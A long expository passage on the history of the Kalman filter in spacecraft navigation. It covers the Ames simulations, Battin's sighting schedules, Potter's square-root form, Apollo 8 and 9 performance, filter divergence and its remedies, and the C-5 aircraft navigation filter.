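They split it into two steps. The term in square brackets is the covariance just after a sighting, and multiplying it by Φ on one side and Φ' on the other gives the covariance after coasting. The arithmetic is unchanged, but the computer can now carry out each step whenever it is needed. The earlier account of the filter used this split version, with its separate prediction and correction steps.

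The filter does not need the sighting times in advance, which is useful on a real flight. In the drifting craft example, the navigator has just measured the craft's position at the end of the first hour, leaving an uncertainty of 0.97 km. If the next sighting comes ten minutes later, the uncertainty has grown to only 1.13 km, and the filter uses a position gain of 0.56. If the crew are busy and the sighting has to wait three hours, the uncertainty has grown to 4.7 km and the gain rises to 0.96.

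Two simplifications reduced the calculation. The general version of the Ames filter estimates the instrument's errors along with the craft's position and velocity. If those errors are unrelated from one sighting to the next, the best prediction of the next error is always zero, so the computer can leave the errors out of the state. For three angles with one source of error each, this reduces the state from nine numbers to six. The angles also depend on the craft's position but not its velocity, so half of H is zero and the computer can find the gain using only three-by-three matrices.

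In the cycle that Smith and colleagues set out, the computer waits until the crew take a sighting. It then integrates the equations of motion from its last estimate to the time of the sighting, calculating Φ as it goes. Next it runs the prediction and correction steps, calculating H from the predicted position. Finally, it stores the new estimate and covariance for the next sighting.

The crew would have minutes or even hours between sightings, so a fairly slow computer would do, and it could be switched off in between to save power. Smith and colleagues were more concerned that the crew might wait too long for an improved position after taking a sighting.

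They could also design the estimator without designing the rest of the guidance system. The most developed rocket engines of the time had high thrust, so the craft would correct its path in a few short bursts and coast in between. While it coasted, the navigator only had to estimate the trajectory. A companion NASA report by McLean, Schmidt and McGee dealt with the corrections.

### The simulated flight

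To test the method, Smith and colleagues wrote a Fortran program for an IBM 704, a large ground computer. The simulated crew took 20 sightings, the first half an hour after injection and the rest at six-minute intervals. Each sighting consisted of three angles, two for the direction of the Earth and one for half the width of its disc.

With an instrument error of 20 seconds of arc, the position error after the last sighting was typically about 4.8 km. The program also predicted how far the craft would miss its planned point near the Moon. This prediction started at zero and rose towards the true miss of 4,528 km as the sightings came in. It rose more slowly with a less accurate instrument, because the filter gave each reading less weight.

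Taking sightings every three minutes instead of every six gave 39 sightings in the same two hours and reduced the typical error by about 20% in position and 17% in velocity. Averaging almost twice as many independent readings would have reduced it by about 28%. The improvement was smaller because some of the accuracy came from what the engineers already knew about the injection errors, and extra sightings do not improve that knowledge.

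Smith and colleagues drew the uncertainty in position as an ellipse, with its long axis roughly along the line from the craft to the Earth. The ellipse had this shape because angular errors affected the estimated distance more than the sideways position. An error of 20 seconds of arc in the measured direction of the Earth moves the estimated position sideways by only about 2 km at 20,000 km from the Earth's centre, and 10 km at 100,000 km. The same error in half the disc's width changes the estimated distance by 6 km and 150 km, as given earlier.

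In three further runs, Smith and colleagues added a constant error of 5 seconds of arc to one of the angles without accounting for it in the filter. The error made almost no difference in either of the two direction angles, but in the angle for the Earth's width it increased the errors in position and velocity by about a third, although it was only a quarter of the size of the random error. The filter reduces random errors by combining many readings, but a constant error affects every reading in the same way. They suggested adding such errors to the state where necessary and warned designers to investigate them carefully.

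In all but those three runs, the program generated its readings from the same assumptions the filter used. The simulation therefore showed that the equations worked and how accurate they could be under those assumptions, but not whether the assumptions suited a real spacecraft. It also covered only the first two and a half hours of a flight that would take more than three days to reach the Moon. Each run took about 15 minutes on the IBM 704 and needed about 13,000 words of storage, some of it for features the study did not use. The method still lacked a flight computer, an instrument, a timetable of sightings and a realistic description of the errors.

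Smith and colleagues also noted that their use of optimisation theory was unusual. Engineers often used the theory to judge systems they had designed in some other way, but Smith and colleagues used its equations as the design itself. An engineer who accepted the assumptions had very little left to invent before writing the program. The same equations could serve satellites near the Earth, spacecraft bound for other planets, and tracking stations on the ground.

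### Battin's derivation at MIT

At the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, which was working on Apollo's guidance and navigation, Richard Battin reached the same recursive estimator with a shorter derivation. *A Statistical Optimizing Navigation Procedure for Space Flight* (Battin, 1961) starts with a method that uses no statistics. The measured angle between a star and a nearby body gives the craft's deviation from its planned path in one direction. Six such angles, taken at different times, give six equations, which the computer solves together for the six unknown deviations in position and velocity. Extra sightings would improve the answer because the instrument is imperfect, and Battin wanted to use them without solving a large set of equations again each time.

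He assumed that the new estimate should equal the predicted one plus some weights multiplied by the innovation. He then looked for the weights that minimise the mean squared error. For one angle at a time, they are

w = P h / a, with a = h' P h + σ²

Here P is the covariance before the sighting, h is a list of six numbers describing how the angle changes with the state, and σ² is the variance of the instrument's error. This is the Kalman gain for a single reading. Battin also showed that the weights minimize the mean squared error, because changing them by any amounts y increases it by the sum of the squares of y multiplied by a.

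Engineers already knew least squares and a little calculus, so this derivation was easier to follow than Kalman's projections. But it proves less, because it assumes the form of the update.

Battin credited Kalman with presenting the recursive form of the estimator, thanked Schmidt for directing him to Kalman's "excellent work", and said that Schmidt and his associates were the first to apply it to space navigation. He also claimed to have worked independently of Ames, writing that he had done his own research without any detailed knowledge of what Schmidt was doing. These acknowledgements appear in a version of the report that he revised in May 1962, so they do not show what he knew when he first derived the equations or how much he had worked out before he read Kalman.

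The two groups were certainly in touch by then. Battin had extended his method to handle instrument errors that persist from one sighting to the next. He added the current error to the state as a seventh number that decays exponentially with time. Gerald Smith of Ames found a basic mistake in Battin's first treatment of these errors, and Battin thanked him for correcting it.

Battin worked throughout with small deviations from a reference path, whereas the Ames group recommended linearising around the current estimate. His report was more ambitious in one respect, because he also asked which sightings the crew should take.

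At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, Kenelly wrote *Introduction to the Kalman-Schmidt Filter* for technical staff who knew little probability theory. Kenelly considered the filter superior to least squares because a single observation does not have to determine the vehicle's position. That is an advantage over the smoothing and two-sighting schemes that Ames had compared, but JPL's batch fit could also use single observations. Engineers now usually use "Schmidt–Kalman filter" for a different method, a version that allows for unknown instrument errors without estimating them.

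### Which star, and when?

A crew can take only a limited number of sightings, and every course correction uses propellant. Battin divided the flight into a series of decision points. At each one, the computer would choose whether to correct the course, take a sighting or do nothing.

It would correct the course only if the uncertainty in the calculated correction was small compared with the correction itself. Otherwise it would search all available pairs of a star and a nearby body for the one that would most reduce the predicted position error at the Moon. The crew would take that sighting only if the reduction was large enough. Battin found that the rule for corrections worked well except for the last one, whose timing was critical. For most of his calculations he therefore fixed the correction times in advance, at 5, 20, 52 and 61.5 hours into the flight.

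He also worked out the best direction for a sighting. If the instrument were perfect and the navigator wanted only to reduce the current position error, the best sighting would measure position along the longest axis of the uncertainty. But the angle between a star and the centre of a planet's disc measures position only at right angles to the line of sight to the planet. In the Ames simulation, the longest axis lay roughly along the line to the Earth, so measuring the angle between a star and the Earth would have done little to shorten it. A sighting on the Moon, in a different part of the sky, could have helped more. Battin's schedules often switched between the two bodies.

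Battin's main example was a flight that passed about 60 miles above the Moon after 62.6 hours and took 126.4 hours in all. The assumed injection errors were 10,000 ft in altitude, 15,000 ft across the track and 5,000 ft along it, with velocity errors of 15, 6 and 4 ft/s in the same directions. Together, these are about three times as large as the errors in the Ames simulation. At long range, the sextant had a typical error of 0.05 milliradian, or about 10 seconds of arc. Close to the Earth or the Moon, Battin increased the error to allow for the difficulty of locating the horizon exactly.

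Battin paired each of the 20 brightest stars with the Earth and with the Moon, which gave 40 possible sightings at each decision point. The computer ruled out any that pointed within 15 degrees of the Sun or required the sextant to span more than 70 degrees, and sightings had to be at least 15 minutes apart. He did not have to simulate any readings, since the covariance equations don't use them.

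### Why more sightings did not always help

Battin varied how useful a sighting had to be before the crew would take it. A stricter rule meant fewer sightings. For the flight out to the Moon, he found:

| Sightings | Uncertainty in final position (miles) | Distance from planned position (miles) | Total course corrections (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.70 | 3.9 | 52 |
| 77 | 1.10 | 7.1 | 56 |
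| 55 | 1.10 | 8.7 | 59 |
| 40 | 1.20 | 11.0 | 78 |
| 32 | 0.84 | 17.4 | 68 |

All the figures are typical values from the covariance calculation. The schedule with 115 sightings gave the smallest uncertainty, but the one with 32 did better than those with 40, 55 and 77.

Battin traced the difference between the 32-sighting and 40-sighting schedules to the last hour of the flight. The first had three sightings after the final course correction, and the second had only two. Those late sightings mattered far more than the early ones. In his detailed history of the 40-sighting flight, the predicted uncertainty at the Moon was 2,528 miles after the first sighting and 11.2 miles after the thirty-eighth. The last two sightings, both on the Moon, reduced it to 3.9 and then 1.2 miles.

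The same angular error in a sextant sighting produces a larger position error at a greater distance. At 100,000 miles, an error of 0.05 milliradian corresponds to a position error of about 5 miles. At 5,000 miles from the Moon, the same sextant measures position to within about half a mile, even with Battin's half-mile allowance for uncertainty in the horizon.

Adding a sighting to a given schedule can never increase the uncertainty that the filter calculates. But the stricter rule changed the times of the sightings as well as their number, so the 40-sighting schedule was not the 32-sighting schedule with eight more added.

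The uncertainty also measures only how well the crew know where they are. With 32 sightings, they would typically know their final position to within 0.84 mile but be 17.4 miles from their planned position. Sightings after the last correction improve the estimate without changing the path. On a flight that passes only 60 miles above the Moon, a crew might well prefer the schedule with 115 sightings, which would typically keep them within 4 miles of the plan.

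The quality of the sightings mattered at least as much as their number. Battin repeated the calculation with the Sun in different directions, so that different parts of the Earth and the Moon were lit. The number of sightings stayed between 39 and 41, but the final uncertainty ranged from 1.2 to 6.5 miles. In another set of runs, he kept the number at 76 or 77 and increased the uncertainty in the Moon's horizon from 0.5 to 5 miles, which raised the final uncertainty from 1.1 to 5.4 miles.

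On the way home, more sightings consistently helped, but with diminishing returns. The final uncertainty was 4.3 miles with 10 sightings, 1.8 miles with 28, and 1.5 miles with 97. Fewer sightings also meant larger corrections, which totaled 211 mph with 10 sightings and 99 mph with 28.

In Battin's detailed histories, the velocity corrections for a round trip with 40 sightings on the way out and 28 on the way home total 177 mph, or about 260 ft/s. This is roughly half of the 500 ft/s that planners had first allowed. The 177 mph total is typical, so a real craft would need to carry extra propellant in case its flight required larger corrections.

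## How did the filter perform on the Apollo flights?

By December 1968 the filter ran on a computer that filled one cubic foot, weighed 70 pounds (32 kg) and used 70 watts. On Apollo 8 it accurately estimated the spacecraft's path past the Moon from sextant sightings. But NASA's main source of navigation data was ground tracking, and Mission Control loaded the tracking figures into the computer before every manoeuvre. The onboard filter was more important during rendezvous, when two spacecraft had to meet in orbit.

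### The program in the command module

The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Guidance System Operations Plan for Manned CM Earth Orbital and Lunar Missions* (1968) gives the equations for Colossus, the program for the command module, which carried the crew home. Between the Earth and the Moon, the filter estimated the usual six numbers for position and velocity. In lunar orbit it estimated nine, because the crew navigated by landmarks whose own positions were uncertain, and each sighting improved the estimates for both the craft and the landmark. For rendezvous with the lunar module, the returning lander, the filter went back to six numbers, and the crew chose which of the two craft they described.

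On the way between the Earth and the Moon, the navigator took a sighting by moving the image of a star in the sextant until it touched the horizon of either body, then pressing a button. The computer recorded the time and the angle, which the sextant gave in steps of 10 seconds of arc. To predict the craft's position and velocity at that time with less computation, it calculated a simple orbit around one body by formula and integrated only the small departures from that orbit.

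Next the computer worked out what the angle should have been. Because the Earth is slightly flattened, its horizon follows an ellipse in the plane of the craft and the star. The computer found the two lines from the craft that just touch this ellipse and used the one for the edge the navigator had chosen. It also corrected for aberration, the shift in a star's apparent direction caused by the observer's motion. The Earth's motion around the Sun alone can shift a star by about 20 seconds of arc, twice the sextant's step.

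Before applying the filter's correction, the computer displayed the size of the proposed changes in position and velocity. The navigator could accept them, or reject them and take the sighting again. He had to judge for himself whether the changes were reasonable, based on the time since the last update and how well he thought the sighting had gone.

During rendezvous, sightings came about once a minute, so the program accepted small changes automatically and required the crew's approval only for large ones. This approval step was mainly meant to catch tracking of the wrong object. Sunlight reflected from the lunar module could look like a star, and the navigator might have to watch it for a few minutes to see whether it moved against the background.

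The program discarded its record of the errors whenever the ground sent a new position and velocity for the craft, because the old record did not describe the errors in the new figures. It also discarded the record after a switch between rendezvous and other navigation, or when the crew commanded it to. At the next sighting, it started again from preset uncertainties in position and velocity, with no correlation between them.

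### Carrying a square root of the covariance

The record of errors was not the covariance matrix P itself. James Potter, an engineer at the Instrumentation Laboratory, had found a way to carry a matrix W instead, where

P = W W'

W is a kind of square root of P. For a single reading, with h and σ² as in Battin's equations, the update is

z = W' h

a = z' z + σ²

w = W z / a

W⁺ = W − w z' / (1 + √(σ²/a))

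Here w is the same list of weights that Battin had derived, because z' z equals h' P h and W z equals P h. Multiplying W⁺ by its own transpose gives the covariance that the ordinary filter would produce. The two forms differ only in how the computer's rounding errors affect them.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures. A craft drifts along a straight line, with standard deviations of 1 km in its initial position and 3 m/s in its velocity. After seven hours, each 1 m/s of velocity error has added 25.2 km to the position error. The exact position variance is then 5,716.36 km², the velocity variance is 9 m²/s², and the covariance is 226.8. The computer stores these as 5,720, 9 and 227.

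The navigator now measures the position with a standard deviation of 1 km. The ordinary form calculates the new velocity variance as

9 − 227²/5,720 = 9 − 9.01 = −0.01

A variance cannot be negative. The position variance is wrong too, because 5,720 + 1 rounds back to 5,720, so the position gain becomes exactly 1 and the variance falls to zero. If the craft drifts for another hour, the computed position variance becomes −0.13. The gain for the next reading is about −0.15, so the filter moves its position estimate away from the measurement.

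In the square-root form, W starts with 1 and 3 on its diagonal. After seven hours its rows are (1, 75.6) and (0, 3), which can be written exactly with three significant figures. Applying the update and rounding at every step gives rows of (0.01, 0.8) and (−0.0393, 0.03).

| Calculation | Position variance (km²) | Velocity variance (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 0.0031 |
| Ordinary form, three figures | 0 | −0.01 |
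| Square-root form, three figures | 0.64 | 0.0024 |

The square-root form still has rounding errors, and here they make both variances too small. But it cannot produce a negative variance, because each variance is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a row of W.

The Apollo computer kept more than three figures, but it had to handle a much wider range of numbers. In Battin's flight with 40 sightings, the predicted uncertainty at the Moon shrank by a factor of about 2,000, so the variance shrank by a factor of more than four million. W needs roughly half as many digits to cover the same range because its entries are the size of standard deviations.

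Using W also simplified the calculation between sightings. Each of its columns changes with time in the same way as a small error in position and velocity, so the computer integrated the six columns directly and did not have to calculate Φ and multiply it by P. W needed more storage than P, with 36 separate numbers instead of 21, or 81 instead of 45 for the nine-number state. Colossus left out process noise, which would have complicated the method because adding Q to P does not correspond to a simple addition to W. For rendezvous sightings, the program instead increased the assumed measurement error to allow for inaccuracies in the integration.

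Rounding errors also troubled designers of other systems. In AGARD's *Theory and Applications of Kalman Filtering* (1970), Stanley Schmidt and two engineers from Northrop describe a filter for the C-5 transport aircraft. They complain that rounding errors build up too quickly in the ordinary form of the filter, compared with an "unsquared" form. But they consider the unsquared form worthwhile only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of speed and the extra memory it needs.

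### Apollo 8 on the way out

Apollo 8 left the Earth on 21 December 1968 with Frank Borman, Jim Lovell and William Anders on board. Lovell navigated and took more than 200 sightings during the six-day flight. Two weeks after the landing, David Hoag, who directed the technical work on Apollo at the Instrumentation Laboratory, reported that the scatter in Lovell's sightings was rarely more than 10 seconds of arc, except close to the Earth or the Moon (Hoag, 1969, *Report on Apollo 8*).

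The Earth's horizon was harder to sight precisely than the stars because the atmosphere has no sharp edge. A filter in the sextant that improved the view of coastlines also removed the blue light that would have helped define an edge. Early sextants had a blue-sensitive photometer to detect the horizon, but the designers removed it once NASA chose ground tracking as the main source of navigation data. Lovell therefore had to pick a level in the haze by eye. A few weeks before the flight, he practised on a simulator at MIT and consistently chose a level 32.8 km above the sea.

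In flight he chose one about 8 km lower, according to Hoag's memo. At 60,000 km from the Earth, that difference is equivalent to 27 seconds of arc, nearly three times the sextant's step. At 260,000 km it is only about 6 seconds.

NASA expected an error of this kind and planned to measure it, as described in *Apollo Navigation, Guidance, and Control Systems* (Hoag, 1969), a fuller account from April. Lovell took 11 sightings while the spacecraft was still near the Earth, and engineers compared them with the position from ground tracking. They concluded that he was using a level of 18.2 km and entered that figure into the computer. Later in the flight they decided that 23 km was more accurate but thought the difference too small to bother with.

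After the first course correction, the onboard computer restarted from ground control's values for position and velocity. The filter then updated them using Lovell's sightings. Its prediction of the spacecraft's lowest point over the Moon is one measure of its progress.

| Sightings since the previous row | Predicted lowest altitude over the Moon (km) |
|---|---|
| None (values from the ground) | 129 |
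| 31 on the Earth's horizon | −59 |
| 9 on the Earth's horizon, about 260,000 km away | 172 |
| 16 on the Moon's horizon, about 83,000 km away | 124 |
| 15 on the Moon's horizon, about 56,000 km away | 125 |
| Later reconstruction from ground tracking | 127 |

After 31 sightings, the filter had turned a good prediction into one in which the craft hit the Moon. Hoag was not surprised, because the craft was far from both the Earth and the Moon. The sextant was also slightly out of adjustment. Before the next nine sightings, Lovell recalibrated it, changing its zero by one step. Entering the ground's values may also have contributed, because the program then replaced its old error matrix with preset uncertainties. If these were larger than the actual errors in the ground's values, the filter would have given too much weight to the sightings.

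The first few sightings of the Moon's horizon corrected the estimate a good deal, and the rest hardly changed it. An error of 10 seconds of arc corresponds to 4 km at a distance of 83,000 km, but almost 13 km at 260,000 km. The final prediction was about 2.4 km lower than the later reconstruction. This is fairly strong evidence that the filter could find the path by itself, because the lunar sightings corrected a large error without the ground's figure for the Earth's horizon. Battin had found before the flights that late sightings near the Moon would matter most, and Apollo 8 confirmed this. A crew out of contact with the Earth would have been wise to wait for those sightings before acting on the filter's predictions.

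By then the onboard and ground values were practically the same, and flight controllers considered using the onboard ones for the burn that would put Apollo 8 into lunar orbit. Hoag thought this would have been an impressive demonstration. But the flight plan called for an update from the ground, and the controllers saw no overriding reason to depart from it.

### Could the crew have come home without the ground?

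Lovell took 138 more sightings on the way back. The computer received new values from the ground when the crew made their one course correction, so its final estimate was not independent of the ground. To find out what would have happened without this update, engineers ran the real sightings through a simulation that started with the onboard values from when the craft came out from behind the Moon.

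The simulated estimate put the angle of entry into the atmosphere at −6.38 degrees, and ground tracking gave −6.48. Both were well within the allowed half a degree either side of −6.5. But the estimates of how fast the craft was losing height differed by 236 ft/s (72 m/s), more than the allowed 200 ft/s (61 m/s). Hoag calls these tolerances conservative.

Lovell took his last sighting 16 hours before entry, but a crew without contact with the ground would have continued taking them. The engineers therefore added the remaining planned sightings to the simulation, with random errors of 10 seconds of arc in the sextant and 3 km in the horizon, and steady errors of 5 seconds of arc and 4 km, respectively. With these sightings added, the error in the rate of descent averaged 26.5 ft/s, with a standard deviation of 41.1 ft/s. An error three standard deviations above the average would be about 150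 ft/s, which is still within the limit.

Hoag concluded that the onboard system had clearly shown it could bring a crew home. His conclusion is reasonable, but it relies partly on sightings that nobody took. The assumed steady horizon error of 4 km was also slightly smaller than the 4.8 km difference between the computer's value of 18.2 km and the later estimate of 23 km.

### What the ground did

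The onboard Kalman filter played a smaller part in the long coasting flight between the Earth and the Moon than popular accounts sometimes suggest. Under the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's plan, the crew would normally use the midcourse navigation program only after losing contact with the ground and abandoning the mission. On an ordinary outward flight, Mission Control would send up the craft's position and velocity, along with instructions for each course correction.

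The ground also had much better instruments. Three antennas, each 85 feet (26 m) across and spaced around the Earth, tracked the craft by radio. According to Faget, they measured its distance to about 10 m. The ground computers could measure its velocity to better than a millimetre per second by smoothing a minute of data. These figures apply along the line from the station to the craft, but at least two trackers were always available, and large computers could combine their data. Controllers compared the ground and onboard values before and after each manoeuvre. The crew could also hold the ground's values in a separate part of the onboard computer's memory and review them before accepting them.

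For coasting flight, the ground computers probably used batch least squares, the established method for ground tracking, although Hoag's memo does not say how its ground figures were computed. The choice would have had little effect on accuracy, given the equivalence that Smith and colleagues had shown. Potter and Stern (1963), in *Statistical Filtering of Space Navigation Measurements*, found that the maximum likelihood method, which picks the path that makes the actual measurements most probable, also gives the same answer for linear problems with Gaussian errors. The ground's advantage therefore came mainly from its radio measurements. Ground tracking, not Lovell's sextant, supplied the values used for Apollo 8's manoeuvres.

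During a burn, the onboard computer added up the accelerations measured by its inertial unit, a gyroscope-stabilized platform, and did not use sightings. After the burn behind the Moon on Apollo 8, the computer calculated an orbit of 112 by 313 km, against a planned 111 by 315 km. That accuracy depended on the starting values from the ground and on the inertial unit, and the recursive filter had no direct part in it.

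The onboard system was still necessary in case the radio failed. Near the Moon, controllers sometimes had to choose between onboard sources. Faget recalls that Bill Lear of TRW, an engineering company, developed a way to process tracking data during the lunar module's descent that could help the ground choose between the module's main and backup systems if they disagreed.

### Rendezvous

The filter had more direct influence on rendezvous. On Apollo 7, in October 1968, the crew practised rendezvous in Earth orbit with their rocket's empty upper stage as the target. The computer used only the direction of the stage, which Donn Eisele tracked through the sextant. The computer's solution for the main intercept burn, 18 ft/s, was within a fraction of a foot per second of the ground's. The crew used the onboard solution and needed only one further correction, about 2 ft/s.

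Apollo 9, in March 1969, was a sterner test, because the lunar module could not survive re-entry and its crew had to get back to the command module. Their radar measured the distance to the command module, the rate at which it was changing, and the direction. The filter in the lunar module's computer also estimated a constant misalignment between the radar and the inertial unit, since the two were mounted in different places. Meanwhile, David Scott tracked the lunar module through the command module's sextant, and the ground tracked both craft. Hoag gives each source's solution for the final intercept burn:

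| Source | Forward (ft/s) | Upward (ft/s) | Start of burn after launch (h:min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar module, by radar | 19.4 | 9.7 | 97:57:59 |
| Command module, by sextant | 19.5 | 9.0 | 97:58:09 |
| Ground tracking | 19.6 | 10.5 | 97:57:45 |

The forward components differed by only 0.2 ft/s and the upward ones by 1.5 ft/s. The three sources used different instruments, so an error in one instrument would probably have made their results disagree. The lunar module crew used the solution from their own computer. They made two small corrections, also calculated on board, during the 20-minute coast that followed, and then braked by hand for the final approach.

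## What happened when the filter's model was wrong?

On Apollo 9, the crews and the ground could check a burn by comparing three solutions for it. A Kalman filter's covariance provides no such check, because the computer calculates it from the model alone. If the model is wrong, the gain can keep shrinking as though the estimate were improving. New measurements then have less and less effect, and the actual error grows while the computed error falls. Engineers call this divergence. Hagar (1973), in *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering*, called it perhaps the filter's greatest drawback and described the resulting estimates as "essentially worthless".

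### A filter that expects a constant

Suppose a quantity rises by 0.1 between readings, but an engineer models it as constant, with Q = 0, and measures it with an instrument whose error variance is 1. With no prior information, the filter's estimate is the ordinary average of all the readings.

Suppose a filter models a quantity as constant, but the quantity rises by 0.1 between readings, from 0.1 at the first to 10 at the hundredth. The filter's estimate is the average of the readings, which is 5.05 ignoring measurement noise, so it lags the true value by 4.95. If each measurement has a variance of 1, the computed variance of the estimate is 1/100, a standard deviation of 0.1. The actual error is about 50 times that standard deviation. After 1,000 readings, the lag is 49.95 and the computed standard deviation is 0.03.

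Random drift causes the same problem. If random disturbances with a variance of 0.05 act on the quantity at every step and the engineer still sets Q to zero, the typical error after 100 readings is about 1.3, but the filter again calculates it as 0.1.

If the engineer instead sets Q to 0.05, the variance settles at 0.25 before each reading and 0.2 after it, so the gain stays at 0.2 and the filter reports a standard deviation of about 0.45. With the steady drift of 0.1, the lag settles at 0.4 after each correction. The drift then raises it to 0.5, and the next correction removes a fifth of that. Measurement noise adds a random error of about 0.33, so the typical total error is 0.52, still slightly more than the filter reports.

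Both the Ames simulation and Apollo's Colossus program left out process noise. But each time Colossus restarted from its preset uncertainties, the gain rose again, which limited the effect of earlier errors.

Model errors are harder to handle when a satellite orbits for weeks. Suppose the model omits a small amount of air drag that lowers a satellite in a 93-minute orbit by 10 m a day. A lower orbit is faster, so the satellite is about 700 m ahead of its predicted position after one day and 2.9 km ahead after two. A filter without process noise becomes less able to correct this error as it grows faster.

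### The theory came after the first uses

Kalman and Bucy had warned in 1961 that an optimal filter need not be stable, and Smith and colleagues had simulated an instrument error that their filter didn't model. But engineers started using the filter before anyone had worked out in general how it behaves when its model is wrong. *Application of the Kalman Filter to Aided Inertial Systems* (Sutherland and Gelb, 1968) reports that engineers began applying it to inertial navigation in the early 1960s, soon after the theory appeared.

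NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center then paid for a year's work on whether the filter was stable when used to determine orbits. The work began in April 1964, about three years after Ames had started testing the filter. Sherman (1965) reported the results in *Study to Investigate the Stability in Orbit Determination*.

Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, derived an equation for the covariance of the actual error when the dynamics or the noise covariances are wrong, and gave conditions under which it stays bounded. In the simplest case, where only Q and R are wrong, the engineer first runs the usual covariance equations with the assumed values and keeps the gains. The engineer then puts those gains and the suspected true values into the prediction equation for P and the longer equation for P⁺, which ends in K R K'. Both equations hold for any gain,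 so they give the covariance of the error the filter would actually make if the suspected values were right. If F or H is wrong, the calculation needs further terms, because the error then depends on the state itself. A JPL report, *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, compares actual and computed variances in this way for different assumptions about the process noise and about how long measurement errors persist. The comparison helps an engineer find which mistakes would matter most, but only among those the engineer has thought of.

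Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, showed that the mean squared error can grow without limit, as the lag does in the filter designed for a constant. The paper called this "true" divergence and distinguished it from "apparent" divergence, in which the error settles at a higher level than the filter reports. With Q at 0.05 and a drift of 0.5 per step instead of 0.1, for example, the lag would level off at 2 while the reported standard deviation stayed at 0.45.

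Fitzgerald also found that assuming more process noise may not cure divergence. If the quantity accelerates, each step is larger than the one before. With a gain of 0.2, the lag is roughly four times the latest step, so it grows as long as the steps do. A larger Q slows this growth, but no fixed value stops it, because the filter's state does not include velocity.

In *Decoupled Kalman filters for phased array radar tracking*, Daum and Fitzgerald (1983) analysed two common kinds of divergence in radar trackers as part of a discussion of ill-conditioned matrices.

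### What each repair costs

Engineers have several ways to stop a filter from relying too heavily on a wrong model. All of them give up some accuracy that the filter would have had if the model were right. For the drifting quantity, the results after 100 readings are:

| Filter | Lag | Typical error from measurement noise | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a constant, Q = 0 | 4.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
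| Assumes a constant, Q = 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Averages the last ten readings | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Estimates the drift rate as a second unknown | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Adding process noise is the simplest repair because it changes only one matrix, but the filter then never averages out the measurement noise completely. If the quantity were constant, the filter with Q = 0.05 would have a typical error of 0.33 instead of 0.10. Raising Q to 1 would reduce the lag to 0.06 but double the error from noise to 0.67.

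The engineer also has to choose the value of Q. *Covariance Realism*, a technical paper on orbit determination, calls trial and error the traditional method and warns that it can be prone to failure. The engineer can instead calculate Q from the known uncertainty in the forces, much like Hampton's calculation for an aircraft in gusts, but this works only for forces the engineer can quantify.

A filter with a limited memory uses only recent readings. It has to store them or do extra calculations to remove the effect of older ones, which loses part of the advantage of a recursive method. Age-weighting avoids the storage by reducing the weight of every old reading at each step. In this example, multiplying the old weights by 0.8 each time gives the same steady gain as setting Q to 0.05. Hagar likewise found settings that gave several of these methods equivalent long-run performance.

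Estimating the drift works best in the table because it corrects the model, but it requires a good guess about what is wrong with the model. If the quantity were constant, estimating a drift would double the typical error from 0.10 to 0.20. Each added unknown also makes the covariance matrix larger, and the measurements must contain enough information to separate that unknown from the others.

An engineer can allow for a bias without estimating it. Suppose an instrument has an unknown constant offset with a standard deviation of 0.5, as well as random noise with a variance of 1. After 100 readings of a constant, a filter that leaves out the offset gives a standard deviation of 0.10, while its typical error is 0.51. A filter that treats the offset as a "consider parameter" gives 0.51. The estimate is no better in this simple case, but the navigator knows how far to trust it. *Analysis of Estimation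 Algorithms for Autonomous Navigation with TDRSS Data*, by Dunham, Long and colleagues, compared such filters with filters that used process noise, and with batch least squares, for satellites about 700 km up.

### Checking the innovations

An engineer can also check the innovations for signs of a wrong model. If the model is right, the innovations average zero, have the variance the filter predicts, and are uncorrelated with one another.

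For the filter modeled on a constant, the innovations at readings 21 to 30 average about 1.3. If the model were right, their average would typically be within about 0.3 of zero. The model's error is therefore clear by the thirtieth reading, although no individual innovation is large enough to look suspicious.

A common rule rejects any reading whose innovation is more than, say, three times its predicted standard deviation. The rule protects the filter from a faulty instrument, but it is dangerous when the model is wrong. By about the sixtieth reading, the drift has pushed the average innovation to three standard deviations, so the rule starts rejecting about half the good readings. The estimate then hardly moves, and the gap between it and the true value grows even faster.

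Adaptive filters use the innovations to adjust the model during operation. For instance, if the squared innovations are consistently larger than predicted, the computer increases Q until the predictions match them. Jazwinski (1969) developed such a method in *Adaptive filtering* after filters had diverged in orbit determination. Hagar derived another, which updates its estimate of Q after each measurement, and tested it on simulations of an orbital rendezvous and of a spacecraft with a low-thrust electric engine. The results suggested that such methods could handle the model errors adequately.

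Adaptation is slow or erratic, depending on how many innovations it uses. With Gaussian noise, the average of ten squared innovations typically varies by about 45% by chance. An average over 20 varies by only about 32% but takes twice as long to respond. Engineers also can't tell from large innovations whether the process noise or the measurement noise is larger than they assumed, and the two require opposite changes in the gain.

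Some errors, such as a steady instrument offset that the filter cannot observe, leave no trace in the innovations. The filter soon predicts readings with the same offset, so the innovations look as they should. To find this error, the engineer needs a measurement from another source.

### The C-5 transport aircraft

These problems also arose in an ordinary engineering programme, the navigation system of the C-5, a very large US military transport. Stanley Schmidt, who had left Ames for a private company, and John Weinberg and John Lukesh of Northrop described the work in AGARD's 1970 volume on Kalman filtering.

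The aircraft's inertial unit found its position by adding up accelerations measured on a platform that gyroscopes kept level. Small errors in the gyroscopes and accelerometers made the position drift. The filter estimated these errors using sources such as Doppler radar, barometric altitude and radio position fixes. Before take-off, it also had to level the platform and calibrate the gyroscopes within 25 minutes of a cold start. After that, the designers wanted at least an even chance that the position would drift by less than 0.75 nautical miles (1.4 km) per hour over the first five hours.

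They began by listing every error they thought significant, which came to 67 unknowns. A program on a large ground computer showed that a filter with all 67 would meet the accuracy goals. But the filter had to fit into 2,000 to 3,000 words of the aircraft computer's memory, and the covariance matrix for 67 unknowns contains 2,278 different numbers.

The designers reduced the list to 16, keeping the errors in position, velocity and platform attitude, the gyroscopes' drift and a few instrument errors. They dropped the radar altimeters, which worked only below 2,500 feet, and combined errors that varied at different speeds into one. The largest group they removed was the gyroscope and accelerometer errors that depend on acceleration or rotation. They expected these to do little harm in such a huge transport, though they could have mattered in a fighter. A second program then calculated that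 the smaller filter would lose little accuracy on a typical flight.

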